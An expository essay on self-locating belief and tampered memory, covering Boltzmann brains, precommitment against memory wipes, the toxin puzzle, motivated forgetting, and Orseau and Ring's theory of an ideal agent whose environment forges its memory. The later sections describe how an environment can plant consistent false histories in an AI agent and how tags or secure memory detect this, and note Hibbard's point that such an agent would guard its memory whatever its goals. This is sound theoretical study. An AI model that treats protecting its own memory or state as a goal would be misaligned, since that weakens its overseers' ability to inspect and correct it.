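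The step from "most are" to "I probably am" relies on a principle of indifference. Elga defended one such principle in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. If Dr. Evil learns that somebody has made a duplicate of him, he should think it equally likely that he is the duplicate and that he is Dr. Evil. Philosophers who think your evidence includes what you have really seen and done, not just how things seem to you, can reject the step. A Boltzmann brain has never seen anything, so on their view it doesn't share your evidence.

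Even if we grant the principle, Elga finds no instability. You should then doubt that you are an ordinary human in a large universe, but you might still be, among other possibilities, an ordinary human in a small universe or a Boltzmann brain in a large one. Most experiences a random brain could have are nothing like a human life, so your orderly experience is probably far more likely if you are human. You would then conclude that the universe is small. If the cosmological evidence were strong enough to outweigh this, you would also have to take other explanations seriously, for example that you are insane or the victim of a conspiracy. Wallace (2022), in *A Bayesian analysis of self-undermining arguments in physics*, also concludes that the apparent evidence for large-universe theories doesn't really support them.

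These results depend on assumptions that others dispute. Elga acknowledges that his model assumes one view of how to update beliefs about who and where you are, which halfers and thirders disagree about. In *Disentangling Boltzmann Brains, the Time-Asymmetry of Memory, and the Second Law*, Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025) warn that arguments about Boltzmann brains and arguments about the reliability of data often implicitly depend on one another and can easily become circular.

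A quicker solution is to give self-undermining theories a credence of almost zero from the start, as the physicist Sean Carroll proposes. Elga (2024), in *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains*, objects that this could give us strange powers. Suppose we could create huge numbers of deceived beings, perhaps in computer simulations, and planned to install sensors that would trigger their creation if a nuclear war began. If we are entitled to be almost certain that such beings will never exist, we must also be almost certain that there will be no nuclear war, or that something will always stop us from installing the sensors, and neither conclusion is believable.

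Sinan Dogramaci offers another solution, which is to keep trusting the science. Your only basis for believing that you are a Boltzmann brain would be ordinary science, so you can't use that belief to reject science. Similarly, Ana might say that she can keep trusting her memory, since only a memory makes her suspect tampering. Elga agrees that it would be unreasonable to become confident that you are a Boltzmann brain. But it doesn't follow that you can carry on as before, because you might have to conclude that *something* is badly wrong without knowing what.

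### Going back to what you believed before

Elga shows that when Ana can't trust a memory, she shouldn't always return to the credences she had before she acquired it. That natural proposal gives the right answer in the original Shangri-La, where a traveller goes back to 1/2, but it fails in Elga's version. There, the traveller tosses one coin to choose her route and another to decide whether to sing about peace or joy on the way. She sings about peace. The guardians tamper only with memories of the route, so once inside she should doubt which way she came but still be sure what she sang. If she went back to her credences from before the tosses, she would be at 1/2 about both.

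A defender of the proposal could restrict it to credences about the route, as Spohn's principle suggests. But this also fails if the guardians alter the memories of only 30% of the travellers who take the other route. The traveller's memory is then still some evidence, and by the forged-memory formula her credence that she took the route she remembers should be 0.5/(0.5 + 0.15), or about 0.77.

Elga suggests that she instead *bracket* the memory. She starts from her present credences, sets aside her trust in the memory, and conditionalizes on the fact that she has it. He compares this to learning that a friend is a liar. You stop believing what the friend tells you, but you can still use the fact that he said it as evidence. Unlike going back to her earlier credences, bracketing lets the traveller keep everything else she has learned.

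Bracketing assumes there is a definite answer to what you would believe without the memory. That is plausible when the memory is of a route or a song. For Boltzmann brains, you would have to set aside almost everything you believe, and Elga doubts that the remaining credences are precise enough to support any conclusion. Ana faces the same difficulty if the stranger could have rewritten all her memories. She would need to know how common rescuers and liars are without relying on anything she remembers about people.

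If Ana chooses act by act, she can still decide despite this uncertainty about her past, as long as she trusts that she is safe now and that paying would cost her $100. She should refuse to pay, whatever happened last week. The uncertainty is more dangerous if she follows the best policy, because a fraud who can plant memories may make her remember that people who tell this story are nearly always honest. Her policy would then require her to pay him. To guard against this, she has to count such frauds in n before she meets one, and allow for the possibility that a reassuring memory was planted.

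## Preparing for a wipe and choosing to forget

If Ana learns in advance that somebody may alter her memory, she can prepare. Suppose she knows that the predictor from counterfactual mugging will visit next month. Before the toss, being someone who pays when asked is worth $4,950 to her. But when the predictor asks, she will judge the payment on its own and refuse, unless she remembers promising to pay. She keeps the promises she remembers, so tonight she promises herself that she will pay. With probability w, somebody will erase this promise from her memory before the toss, and the predictor will know whether this has happened.

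If the memory survives, the promise is worth the full $4,950. If it doesn't, Ana would refuse, the predictor foresees this, and she gets nothing. The promise is therefore worth (1 − w) × $4,950.

She could instead train herself until she pays predictors by habit and doesn't need to remember a promise. This disposition is worth $4,950 minus the cost of the training, so it beats the promise if the training costs less than $4,950w. When w is 0.2, the promise is worth $3,960, and Ana should pay up to $990 for the disposition. If nobody can alter her memory, the disposition is worth no more than the promise.

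These figures depend on the predictor knowing whether the wipe will happen. Suppose it knows only that w is 0.2, and forecasts whatever Ana is more likely to do. It then gives her $10,000 after every heads, but she pays only 80% of the time after tails. The promise is then worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × 0.8 × $100 = $4,960, which is $10 more than even a free disposition.

### Notes and contracts

Ana could also write herself a note about the promise. After an erasure, the note would work only if she found it, believed it, and was willing to keep a promise she had only read about. Anyone able to erase her memory of the promise might also be able to forge notes.

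A contract that penalizes refusal doesn't help if she forgets it. Suppose she agrees to pay $500 if she refuses the predictor. While she remembers the contract, she pays the $100 because it is cheaper than the penalty. If her memory of it is erased, she refuses, so she gets nothing on heads and owes $500 on tails, an average loss of $250. With w at 0.2, the contract is worth 0.8 × $4,950 − 0.2 × $250 = $3,910, which is $50 less than the promise. She would do better to leave $100 with a lawyer who has irrevocable instructions to hand it over, as long as the predictor counts that as paying.

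| | Erasure of tonight's events | False memory in their place | Reset to yesterday's state of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Note | Works if she finds and trusts it | Fails if the false memory explains it away | Works if nobody removes it |
| Contract with a penalty | Fails unless someone reminds her | Fails if she "remembers" cancelling it | Fails unless someone reminds her |
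| Lawyer who pays | Works | Works | Works |
| Disposition she already has | Works | Works unless she mistakes the offer for something else | Works only if she had it yesterday |

The lawyer is the most reliable option, but only for an offer Ana can describe in advance. A disposition also covers offers she never thought of, including false ones.

### Why a two-boxer would change before the prediction

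A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem has a reason to change herself before the prediction, but not afterwards. Suppose a pill would turn Ana, a two-boxer, into a one-boxer, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. Taking the pill before the prediction raises her expected payoff from $101,000 to $900,000. Under CDT, this gain counts because taking the pill causes the predictor to expect her to take one box, so she should pay up to $799,000 for it. Once the predictor has filled the box or left it empty, the pill can only make her leave $1,000 behind, so she should refuse it even if it is free.

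A CDT agent that redesigned itself today would therefore take one box if the predictor examined it after the change, and both boxes if the predictor had examined it earlier. It couldn't apply this rule if somebody erased its memory of when it changed.

Many one-boxers think the pill exposes a fault in CDT. If Ana would pay $799,000 to stop being a two-boxer, she could apparently save the money and take one box. Two-boxers answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. If an eccentric paid $1,000,000 to everyone who believed that seven was an even number, it might be worth taking a pill to acquire the belief, but seven would still be odd. One-boxers can reply that the eccentric pays for one particular mistake, whereas the predictor's payout depends only on which boxes it expects Ana to take, however she reasons. A two-boxer will say that the payout still depends on a forecast of her choice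 and not on the choice itself.

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, accepts that a rational agent might end up taking one box but denies that she could rationally *decide* to. He uses "binding", a term from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, for turning one's future self into an automaton that is sure to carry out a plan. If Ana knows about the predictor in advance and can bind herself to take one box, she should. When she later takes it, she is carrying out the plan without making a decision. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that ideally rational agents need this ability, and Schwarz has some sympathy with this view.

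Spohn goes further and recommends binding oneself to one-boxing without knowing whether a predictor will ever come. Schwarz objects with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. A demon works out what Ana would do in the *original* problem, and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she would take both boxes there. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge, with these results:

| What the agent would do in Newcomb's problem | Payoff in Newcomb's problem | Payoff in the Revenge |
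|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Being a one-boxer gains $999,000 in the first case and loses $1,000,000 in the second. Binding oneself in advance is therefore worthwhile only if Newcomb's problem is at least slightly more likely than the Revenge, and Schwarz sees no reason to think so. A reader replied that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, which resembles Newcomb's problem, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, their reputation and one another, so ordinary cooperation may not be a Newcomb problem. His objection is strongest against binding oneself blindly and doesn't affect an agent who knows which predictor is coming.

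Part of the dispute may be about words: whether to call the later choice of one box rational, or an irrational act that follows from a rational change. One could also treat commitment as a separate subject. Decision theory would then cover which choice is best given what Ana knows, and a theory of commitment would cover when she should prevent herself from making it. If she resolved today always to act as she would have wanted to bind herself to act, she would pay Parfit's driver and Nesov's predictor without having to claim that she can influence the past.

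A memory wipe gives this difference practical consequences. If Ana pays out of loyalty to a resolution, erasing her memory of making it removes that reason, as far as she can tell. Defenders of updateless choice think she should pay whether or not she ever made a resolution, so for them the erasure doesn't affect whether she should pay.

### A disposition that Ana can't explain

Suppose Ana trained herself to pay predictors, and a wipe then removed her memory of the training. She notices a strong urge to pay but doesn't know where it came from. If a predictor has already made its forecast and is asking her for $100, getting rid of the urge saves her that money, according to act-by-act reasoning. For future predictions, whether she should keep the urge depends on who gave it to her.

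Let g be her credence that she acquired the urge on purpose. Suppose that in this case keeping it is worth $4,950, but that if a fraud planted it, keeping it will cost her $2,000 in false requests. She should keep it if

g × $4,950 > (1 − g) × $2,000

which means that g must be above about 0.29. It is some evidence of her own planning that the urge serves her interests, but a competent fraud would also choose an urge that looked sensible.

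Ana should think about this before the training. If she is likely to remove any urge she can't explain, a good predictor will foresee it and give her nothing, so she has a reason to make the urge hard to remove. Unfortunately, a fraud also has a reason to make an urge hard to remove. She might leave an explanation in a place only she would look, but this fails if the fraud can read her memories before altering them.

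### The toxin puzzle

Ana's training benefits her because it changes what she would do. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a prize that depends only on what you intend. A billionaire offers you $1,000,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a brain scanner detects the intention, the money will be in your account tomorrow morning. You may then change your mind and not drink.

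You would gladly drink the toxin if you had to drink it to get the million. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking won't change that. You know this tonight, so you expect not to drink, and you can't intend to do something while planning to change your mind. Kavka explains this by treating intentions as dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting. Your excellent reason to intend to drink isn't enough, because you have no reason to drink.

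You could get around this by giving yourself a separate reason to drink. Kavka suggests promising someone who won't release you, signing a contract that gives all your assets to your least favourite political party if you don't drink, or hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't. The billionaire's contract forbids such arrangements, along with hypnosis and "forgetting the main relevant facts of the situation". It doesn't forbid a promise to yourself, but Kavka stipulates that you aren't one of the strange people who never release themselves from one. Ana, who keeps every promise she remembers, could win the million by promising herself that she'll drink, though she would then be ill for a day.

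Kavka has to exclude forgetting because it would solve the puzzle. The obstacle to intending to drink is your correct belief that the billionaire pays for the intention alone. Suppose that before midnight a drug replaced this belief with the belief that he pays only people who drink. You would then have a reason to drink, so you would form the intention and the scanner would detect it. In the morning, a friend could tell you the truth, and you could keep the money and pour the toxin away. You would also have to forget your arrangement with the friend, or you would know before midnight that you weren't going to drink.

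Simply erasing facts is less reliable. If you forget the whole offer, you have no reason to drink the toxin, and if you forget only that it is harmful, you still need a reason to drink it, such as thirst. Taking the drug after midnight wouldn't help either. You could predict tonight that you would drink tomorrow, but only because you expected to make a mistake. On Kavka's account, this prediction isn't an intention, so you would probably be ill and get no money.

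Kavka concludes that an agent who has good reasons to intend an act but not to perform it must give up rational action, rational intention or some other part of their rationality, such as a true belief. Deliberate forgetting gives up the true belief, which would be worthwhile for $1,000,000. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, models the puzzle mathematically, finds that following the model would be irrational, and treats this failure as a clue to the nature of intention.

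### Forgetting bad news while knowing that one forgets it

Kavka compares intentions to beliefs, which we also can't choose at will because evidence constrains them. But people can influence which evidence they will remember. In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), the economists Bénabou and Tirole model someone who suppresses bad news about her own ability and knows that she tends to do so.

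This example uses their model with invented figures. Next week, Ana can work on a project that pays $1,000 if it succeeds. Today she may receive bad news about her ability. With probability q she receives none, which counts as good news. Her chance of success is 0.5 after good news and 0.3 after bad, so the project pays an average of $500 or $300. The effort will cost her between $0 and $500, with every amount equally likely, and she will learn the amount next week.

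Ana lacks willpower. Today she thinks she should work whenever the effort costs less than the project is worth. Next week, the effort will be immediate and the reward still distant, so she will value the reward at only 80% of its worth, a fraction Bénabou and Tirole call β. After bad news, she will work only if the effort costs less than $240, although today she would like her limit to be $300. She therefore has a motive to forget the bad news so that she will be more confident next week.

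An agent can lower the probability λ that she will recall bad news, for example by dwelling on praise or avoiding reminders. She can lose memories but can't invent them. If she loses a memory, she must also forget what she did to lose it, or she could work out what it was.

If she recalls nothing bad next week, either there was no bad news or she has forgotten it. Her credence that the news was good should be

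q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − λ))

With q = 0.6 and λ = 0.5, this is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.75. Out of 100 such weeks, she gets good news in 60 and bad news in 40, and she forgets the bad news in 20 of those 40. She therefore recalls nothing bad in 80 weeks, and the news was good in 60 of them. The formula is the same as the forged-memory formula from Shangri-La, with a blank memory in place of a forged one.

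In an equilibrium, her forgetting is the best she can do today given how far she will trust her memory next week, and that trust is accurate given how much she forgets. If forgetting is free, this example has three equilibria:

| Probability of recalling bad news (λ) | Credence in good news if she recalls nothing bad | Highest effort cost she then accepts | Average gain from forgetting bad news she has just received | Average value of the habit, compared with full recall |
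|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $400 | −$6.40 | $0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | $360 | $0 | −$5.76 |
| 0 | 0.6 | $336 | +$2.30 | −$9.22 |

If Ana forgets bad news, she will work at some costs between $240 and $300, which she wants, but also at some costs above $300, which she doesn't. If she normally recalls everything, a blank memory would fully convince her that there was no bad news, and she would become so overconfident that she prefers to remember. If she normally forgets everything, a blank memory would raise her confidence only modestly, so she prefers to forget. In the middle row, the gain and the loss are equal. The same person could therefore be honest with herself or in constant denial, and have no reason to change in either case. With these figures, full recall is the only equilibrium if β is above about 0.83, and complete forgetting is the only one if β is below 0.75.

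### When forgetting pays

Complete forgetting has the lowest value in the table's last column because forgetting bad news also makes good news less convincing. If Ana forgets all bad news, she can't be sure of her ability even when the news was good, so she turns down work that costs between $336 and $400. Bénabou and Tirole show that when all costs are equally likely, as here, self-deception always does worse than full recall.

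Forgetting bad news can benefit Ana if the effort rarely costs enough for this self-doubt to stop her from working. Suppose the effort always costs $270. She would give up if she remembered bad news, but if she forgot it, she would work and gain $30. She would work after good news either way. If the effort always cost $350, forgetting all bad news would stop her from working even after good news, when the project would have earned her $150.

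Bénabou and Tirole show in general that, when forgetting is free, complete forgetting beats full recall if high costs become rare quickly enough. The condition is easier to meet for people with weaker willpower (a lower β). When β is 0.8, doubling the cost has to make it more than 64 times less likely, but eight times is enough when β is 0.5.

People may forget even when forgetting harms them. If Ana's β were 0.7, complete forgetting would be the only equilibrium, and it would cost her an average of $8.74 per project compared with full recall. She should then be willing to pay up to that much to prevent herself from forgetting. Bénabou and Tirole quote Charles Darwin, who immediately wrote down any fact that went against his results because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones. Friends and therapists can also help by remembering for her.

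The bias can also reverse. If ability can substitute for effort, as when a student needs only a pass, a confident student is tempted to work less, so she has a motive to forget her successes.

Forgetting can strengthen a promise to oneself. In *Willpower and personal rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) observe that people forget their past motives and judge themselves by what they did. Suppose Ana has a good reason to break a resolution. If she breaks it and later remembers only that she did, she will think her willpower is weaker than it is. Expecting this gives her a reason to keep the resolution. Such rules can become too rigid, and Bénabou and Tirole connect this rigidity with workaholism and anorexia.

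### Evidence that people forget selectively

Experiments have found the pattern the 2002 model predicts. Zimmermann (2019) found that positive feedback had a lasting effect on people's beliefs while the effect of negative feedback faded, and that people recalled the two kinds differently. *Motivated Memory in Dictator Games* (Saucet and Villeval, 2019) found that people who divided money with others remembered their altruistic choices better than their selfish ones.

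People can also remember bad news but forget how reliable it was. Hagenbach, Jacquemet and Sternal (2025), in *The motivated memory of noise*, gave people messages about themselves and later asked how informative the messages had been. Among those who got negative messages, people without a reminder rated the messages as less informative than people with a reminder did. People without a reminder also kept a better image of themselves.

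It is harder to show that people forget *because* they want to. *Motivated Memory in Economics*, a review, points out that every such study tests for a motive and for selective recall at the same time. Memory also works by association, so one pleasant memory may bring up another without any motive. Zimmermann found that incentives for accurate beliefs weakened the effect, which is easier to explain if people had a motive to forget. There is also some evidence about willpower. In a classroom experiment reported in *Remembering past present biases*, Bakó, Ertl and Kiss (2026) found that students who gave extra weight to immediate rewards recalled fewer of their earlier choices than consistent students did. This fits the model, although inconsistent choices may also be harder to remember.

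The assumption that people know they forget selectively has less support. In *'I would not have done that'*, Sawa, Cremer and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 500 participants in total and found that people selectively forgot unsuccessful guesses within minutes and couldn't detect this by introspection. An earlier version of *Selective Memory Equilibrium* also cites evidence that people are partly or completely unaware of their selective memory.

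Bénabou and Tirole allow for partial awareness by multiplying the term (1 − q)(1 − λ) in the formula by a number between 0 and 1. They find their main results hold as long as this number isn't too low. If it is 0, Ana takes every blank memory as proof of good news. With a β of 0.7, complete forgetting would *gain* her $2.24 per project, because she would never doubt news that really was good.

That figure applies to a single project for which she estimates the odds correctly. *Selective Memory Equilibrium* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2024) studies what happens when someone learns the odds from a selective memory. A person who remembers her good performances better than her bad ones will underestimate how difficult a task is and take it on too often.

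## An agent whose memory its environment can rewrite

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, Ana can lose memories but never acquires a false one. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) study an artificial agent whose environment can erase or replace its entire memory at any moment. They ask whether a sufficiently intelligent agent could tell that this had happened, and they give the agent infinite computing power so that limited intelligence can't explain a failure to notice.

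The analysis starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which no real computer could run. At each step, the agent acts and receives an observation from its environment, which is everything outside the agent. The agent considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives each a prior probability, and rules out those that would have produced different observations from the ones it remembers. It then takes the action with the highest expected value, assuming that it will also choose well later. It breaks ties by a fixed rule, so the same memory always leads to the same action.

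Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons. Nothing in the game can alter the player's memory. A real agent's memory is part of the world, so Orseau and Ring change one rule: at each step, the environment writes a whole history of actions and observations, which becomes the agent's memory. This history may be the old one with a new entry or something else entirely. At first they assume that the agent doesn't know this and treats whatever is in its memory as its past.

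### Checking a memory against one's own habits

Suppose an agent has a left and a right button, and sees a green or red light after each press. Its policy is to start with left, then press left after green and right after red. It finds this record in its memory: left, green, right, green. The record must be false, because the agent would have pressed left after the first green light.

Theorem 1 in the paper is that a history is provably forged if it contains an action that the agent's own policy wouldn't have produced. The test can also expose false observations, but only if they would have led to different actions, so a record can pass the test and still be false. For example, a traveller in Shangri-La who would have walked on in the same way past mountains or sea learns nothing from the test.

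Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, turn a similar test into a policy, which they call a "reality check". The agent acts normally as long as its recorded actions are ones it would have taken. Otherwise it repeats its first action forever. They prove that adding the check makes no difference in ordinary environments, where the history always records what the agent actually did.

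The check can make a difference if the environment simulates the agent with a false history. In one experiment, a program balancing a pole on a cart lost reward whenever it chose differently from a copy that remembered the same actions but no rewards. Both learning algorithms tested did significantly better with the check. The proposed explanation is that the copy soon finds an action in its history that it wouldn't have taken without rewards, and freezes, repeating a single action. The real program then only has to learn which action that is. If an environment could write to the real agent's memory, the check would be a weakness, because one false entry would be enough to make the agent freeze.

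### Cutting the record back

One might hope that a long record of complicated behaviour would be too hard to forge. Theorem 2 rules this out. The environment lets the agent act for a few steps, deletes the last half of the new entries, and changes the last observation that remains. It then repeats the process. Here it does this every four steps to the agent with two buttons:

| Step | What happened in the last four steps | What the agent then remembers |
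|---|---|---|
| 4 | left–green, left–green, left–green, left–green | left–green, left–red |
| 8 | right–green, left–green, left–green, left–green | left–green, left–red, right–green, left–red |

Every press in the right-hand column is the one the agent would have made after the preceding light, because the environment changes only the last light in the shortened record, and the agent's reaction to that light is no longer in the record. After 4,000 steps, the environment has rewritten the memory 1,000 times, and the agent remembers 2,000 steps, all of them consistent with its policy.

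The agent supplies the believable actions itself, so the environment doesn't have to predict anything. The environment also gets more information about the agent than the agent knows it has revealed. By the fourth step, the environment has observed what the agent does after three green lights, but the agent remembers only one. Alexander and colleagues point out that rewinding an agent's environment normally doesn't reveal what the agent would have done on another path, because the agent still remembers the first path. An environment that can also rewind the agent's memory removes this obstacle.

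### Why a trusted clock doesn't suffice

A clock that the environment can't alter would expose these cuts, because after eight steps the agent would see that it remembered only four. Orseau and Ring call a history "watch consistent" if it contains exactly as many steps as have taken place. To forge such a history, the environment must predict how the agent would have responded to lights it never saw, and fill the gaps with those responses.

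An AIXI-like agent isn't computable, so an environment that runs as a program can't simulate it. But the environment can predict the agent once its behaviour becomes simple. Orseau and Ring consider three agents with different goals. They call their conclusions "statements" rather than theorems because they offer arguments where full proofs would need more formal machinery.

The *prediction-seeking* agent tries to predict its next observation. It makes only finitely many mistakes in a world where the light is always green, and likewise in one where it is always red. Suppose that after T steps in either world, it has settled into behaviour that a program can reproduce. An environment can then store the agent's first T actions in each world, along with a rule for generating the later ones. It shows green lights for T steps, then rewrites the agent's memory at every step, alternating between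 a complete history of red lights and one of green lights. Each history has the right number of entries for the current step, and its recorded actions are those the agent would have taken in that world.

The same method works on a *reward-seeking* agent such as AIXI, because in some environments it stops exploring and settles into a computable routine. Even if the agent were made to explore forever, it would still have to spend a growing share of its time collecting rewards. If the environment can predict those times, it can forge the agent's history during them.

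The *knowledge-seeking* agent tries to rule out possible environments as quickly as it can. Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can forge this agent's history only finitely many times without contradicting the agent's policy or the clock. Suppose a program could keep predicting that the agent would press left. Two environments could then behave identically after left but differently after right, and the agent would never find out which one it was in because it would never press right. This contradicts Orseau's earlier result that such an agent eventually learns its environment. So no program can keep predicting the agent, and without predictions the environment can't keep writing believable histories.

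Orseau and Ring acknowledge that this argument doesn't show that the environment needs to predict the agent, since some mechanical change might turn a true history into a false but consistent one. Swapping every 0 and 1 in the record wouldn't work, because the agent's first action is always the same, but they don't rule out subtler changes. The convergence result is also about agents whose memories stay intact, and it depends on the environment being deterministic, as Orseau and Ring assume here. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), noise distracts one type of knowledge-seeking agent, which looks for observations that it can't predict.

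"Finitely many times" may also be less reassuring than it sounds, because an environment could contain a table of the agent's first million responses and use it to forge memories until the table ran out.

### Whoever can predict an agent can forge its past

The environment can forge a memory that passes both tests only if it can correctly predict what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose, as the predictor does in counterfactual mugging. It can then write a past that the agent can't distinguish from its real one.

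The knowledge-seeking agent is deterministic, so it can check every action in its memory, but no program can work out those actions in advance. This unusual defence is possible only because the agent isn't computable. If a deterministic agent ran on an actual computer, an environment with a copy of its program and enough computing power could invent a sequence of lights, run the copy on it, and record the copy's presses. The resulting false memory would have the right length and contain only actions that the agent would have taken.

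Orseau and Ring argue that encrypting its history would protect the agent, at best, in environments that give it some way to change its own memory. If the environment writes only green lights into the record whatever the agent does, the agent cannot store encrypted data there.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) thinks it is more realistic to assume that part of the agent's memory is secure, so that the environment can neither read nor change it. This part could be small because it only has to hold a secret key, which the agent uses to calculate a short tag for each record in the vulnerable part. Somebody who altered a record without knowing the key couldn't calculate the matching tag. An old record put back with its old tag would still pass, so the agent would also need something like a secure count of its steps. Even when the tags reveal tampering, the agent can't use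 them to recover what it has lost. Hibbard adds that such an agent would have a reason to protect its secure memory whatever its other goals were.

### A coin that beats every deterministic agent

Theorem 3 is about what an agent can earn, and Orseau and Ring prove it with a simple environment. With two buttons, it works as follows:

1. The agent presses a button. The environment gives it no reward and replaces its memory with the word "blank".
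2. The agent presses a button again. The environment notes which one, gives no reward, and writes "blank" again.
3. From then on, the environment gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent presses the *other* button. If the agent presses the same button as in step 2, it gets nothing and its memory again reads "blank".

A deterministic agent has the same memory at step 3 as at step 2, so it presses the same button, gets nothing and finds "blank" in its memory again. It repeats this forever, so its average reward is 0. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step presses the other button half the time, so its average reward approaches 1/2. If the deterministic agent could remember step 2, it could switch buttons at step 3 and get a reward of 1 at every step from then on.

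For larger numbers of buttons, the paper gives the random agent's average as 1 divided by the number of buttons, and Hibbard repeats this. But under the rules, the average should be 1 minus that fraction. With ten buttons, a random press differs from the noted one nine times in ten, so the average is 0.9. With two buttons, both formulas give 1/2.

Like the absent-minded driver, the agent gains by randomizing. Hibbard compares the result to matching pennies, where someone who chooses heads or tails at random wins half the games on average, however well the opponent predicts. The environment in Theorem 3 only needs to store one press that the agent has forgotten, so it doesn't have to predict anything.

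The theorem shows that such an environment exists, but that alone isn't a reason to toss coins, because a different environment might reward the agent for *repeating* its second press. If the theorem's environment has probability p and this other one has probability 1 − p, an agent that always presses left has an expected average reward of 1 − p, while a coin-tosser's is 1/2 in either environment. The coin-tosser therefore does better only if p is above 1/2.

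Deterministic agents have limitations even when nobody alters their memories. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a theorem by Lattimore and Hutter about the gap between an agent's eventual performance and the best possible performance, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can guarantee a gap of less than 1/4 in every environment of a broad class. Kim and Lee's own agent occasionally acts at random, and they prove that under certain conditions it can bring the gap below any chosen size.

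Acting randomly makes it harder for an agent to check its memory. Orseau and Ring list this as an open question. An agent that presses left with probability 0.9 should be suspicious of a record with 50 left presses out of 100, but it could have produced any sequence. A forger who knew the agent's probabilities could also use them to generate a random record. The forger wouldn't have to predict individual presses, because the agent couldn't say which ones it would have made.

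### An agent that knows its memory may be altered

In the last part of the paper, the agent knows that the environment writes its memory. It doesn't know how many steps it has taken and can rely only on its present memory m.

Orseau and Ring define the agent's best policy as the one with the highest ex ante value, averaged over all the environments the agent might be in. They find this definition uninformative because it doesn't specify what the agent should believe when it finds m in its memory. To form that belief, the agent has to consider how likely each environment was to produce m.

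They begin with an agent that only observes. Let w be an environment's prior probability, and let γ_t be a discount, a number that gives step t its weight. The environment's contribution to the probability of m is

w × (the sum of γ_t over all steps t at which the environment produces m) / (the sum of γ_t over all steps)

The agent can then divide each environment's contribution by the total for all environments to get its credence in that environment. The calculation has the same form as the forged-memory formula from Shangri-La, with many possible histories instead of two.

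Suppose the weights are 1/2 for the first step, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third and so on, which add up to 1. The agent considers three environments that were equally probable to begin with:

| When the environment produces m | Sum of the weights | Credence, given m |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | 1 | 0.56 |
| At every odd-numbered step | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Only at step 3 | 0.125 | 0.07 |

The agent needs the discount because it may have taken any number of steps. If every step had the same weight, the first two environments would both have an infinite sum, and the agent couldn't compare them. Equal weights also can't add up to 1 over infinitely many steps. But the discount favors early steps. An environment that produced m only at step 10 would have a sum of about 0.001, although the agent has no evidence in its memory that step 3 is more likely than step 10. Orseau and Ring suggest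 weights based on the length of the shortest description of the number t, which they say is as close as possible to treating all steps equally.

An environment also counts for more if it produces m more often, which is how thirders reason about Sleeping Beauty. If heads produces her waking memory at step 1 and tails produces it at steps 1 and 2, the weights above give heads 0.5 and tails 0.75, so her credence in heads is 0.4. Her credence approaches 1/3 as the weights fall more slowly. Orseau and Ring mention that one could drop the discount by counting only the first time an environment produces a memory. Beauty's credence would then be 1/2, as halfers say. They doubt that this rule gives the right probability in general, but they give no argument.

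### When the agent's own actions matter

The calculation gets harder once the agent's actions influence what the environment writes. To choose an action, the agent must predict what it will do at the next step. But at the next step it won't remember this one, so it will have to consider every past that could have produced the memory it has then, including what it would have done in each. The agent's policy and its beliefs about the past therefore depend on each other.

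Orseau and Ring avoid this regress by treating every possible sequence of past actions as equally likely. With two actions, each sequence of t actions has probability 1/2^t. Suppose the agent's memory is a string of ten 1s. One environment, the "copycat", records the agent's actions, so it produces this memory only if the agent chose 1 ten times in a row. Another adds a 1 to the memory at each step whatever the agent does. If the two were equally probable at the start, the agent should now think the second is 1,024 times as likely as the first.

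This is a strange result for an agent that always chooses 1. After ten steps, the copycat would certainly have given it exactly this memory, so the memory shouldn't count against the copycat. The rule avoids circularity by ignoring what the agent knows about its own policy, although Theorem 1 relies on that knowledge. Orseau and Ring say that their probabilities can be used to define the best policy, with equations similar to AIXI's, but they don't write them out. They also acknowledge that there may be no perfect way to assign probabilities to memories.

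Wyeth and Hutter study an agent that expects the same laws to explain its actions and its observations. The agent therefore treats its past actions as evidence about which environment it is in, which Wyeth and Hutter describe as a kind of evidential decision theory. Even with its memory intact, the agent may fail to learn an environment that repeats each action back to it if an adversary chooses those actions. A technical correction to the agent's probabilities solves this problem for deterministic environments.

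### If the environment can also rewrite the agent

Orseau and Ring end by asking what would happen if the environment could alter the agent's program as well as its memory. The test in Theorem 1 would no longer work, because an action the agent wouldn't take now might be one it really took yesterday, when it had a different program.

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), a companion paper, takes up this case. For every reward-seeking agent, there is an environment that never rewards it but always rewards every other agent. Tossing a coin helps in Theorem 3 but not here, because the reward depends on which agent is acting, regardless of what it does.

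The paper then considers an agent that the environment also computes, step by step, like a pattern of cells in a simulated world. After the first step, there may be no clear boundary between the agent and the environment. Orseau and Ring conclude that only whoever writes the initial program makes a genuine choice. The remaining problem is to find the program with the highest expected value from the start, among programs up to a given length. All later decisions are part of what the environment does with that program, so they are no longer treated as separate choices.

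To solve this problem, the programmers would need to know how likely the environment is to turn one program into another. Hibbard objects that the paper provides no way to calculate these probabilities, and Orseau and Ring concede this. Wyeth and Hutter think the model captures all the problems of being part of one's environment, but they doubt that we can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions.
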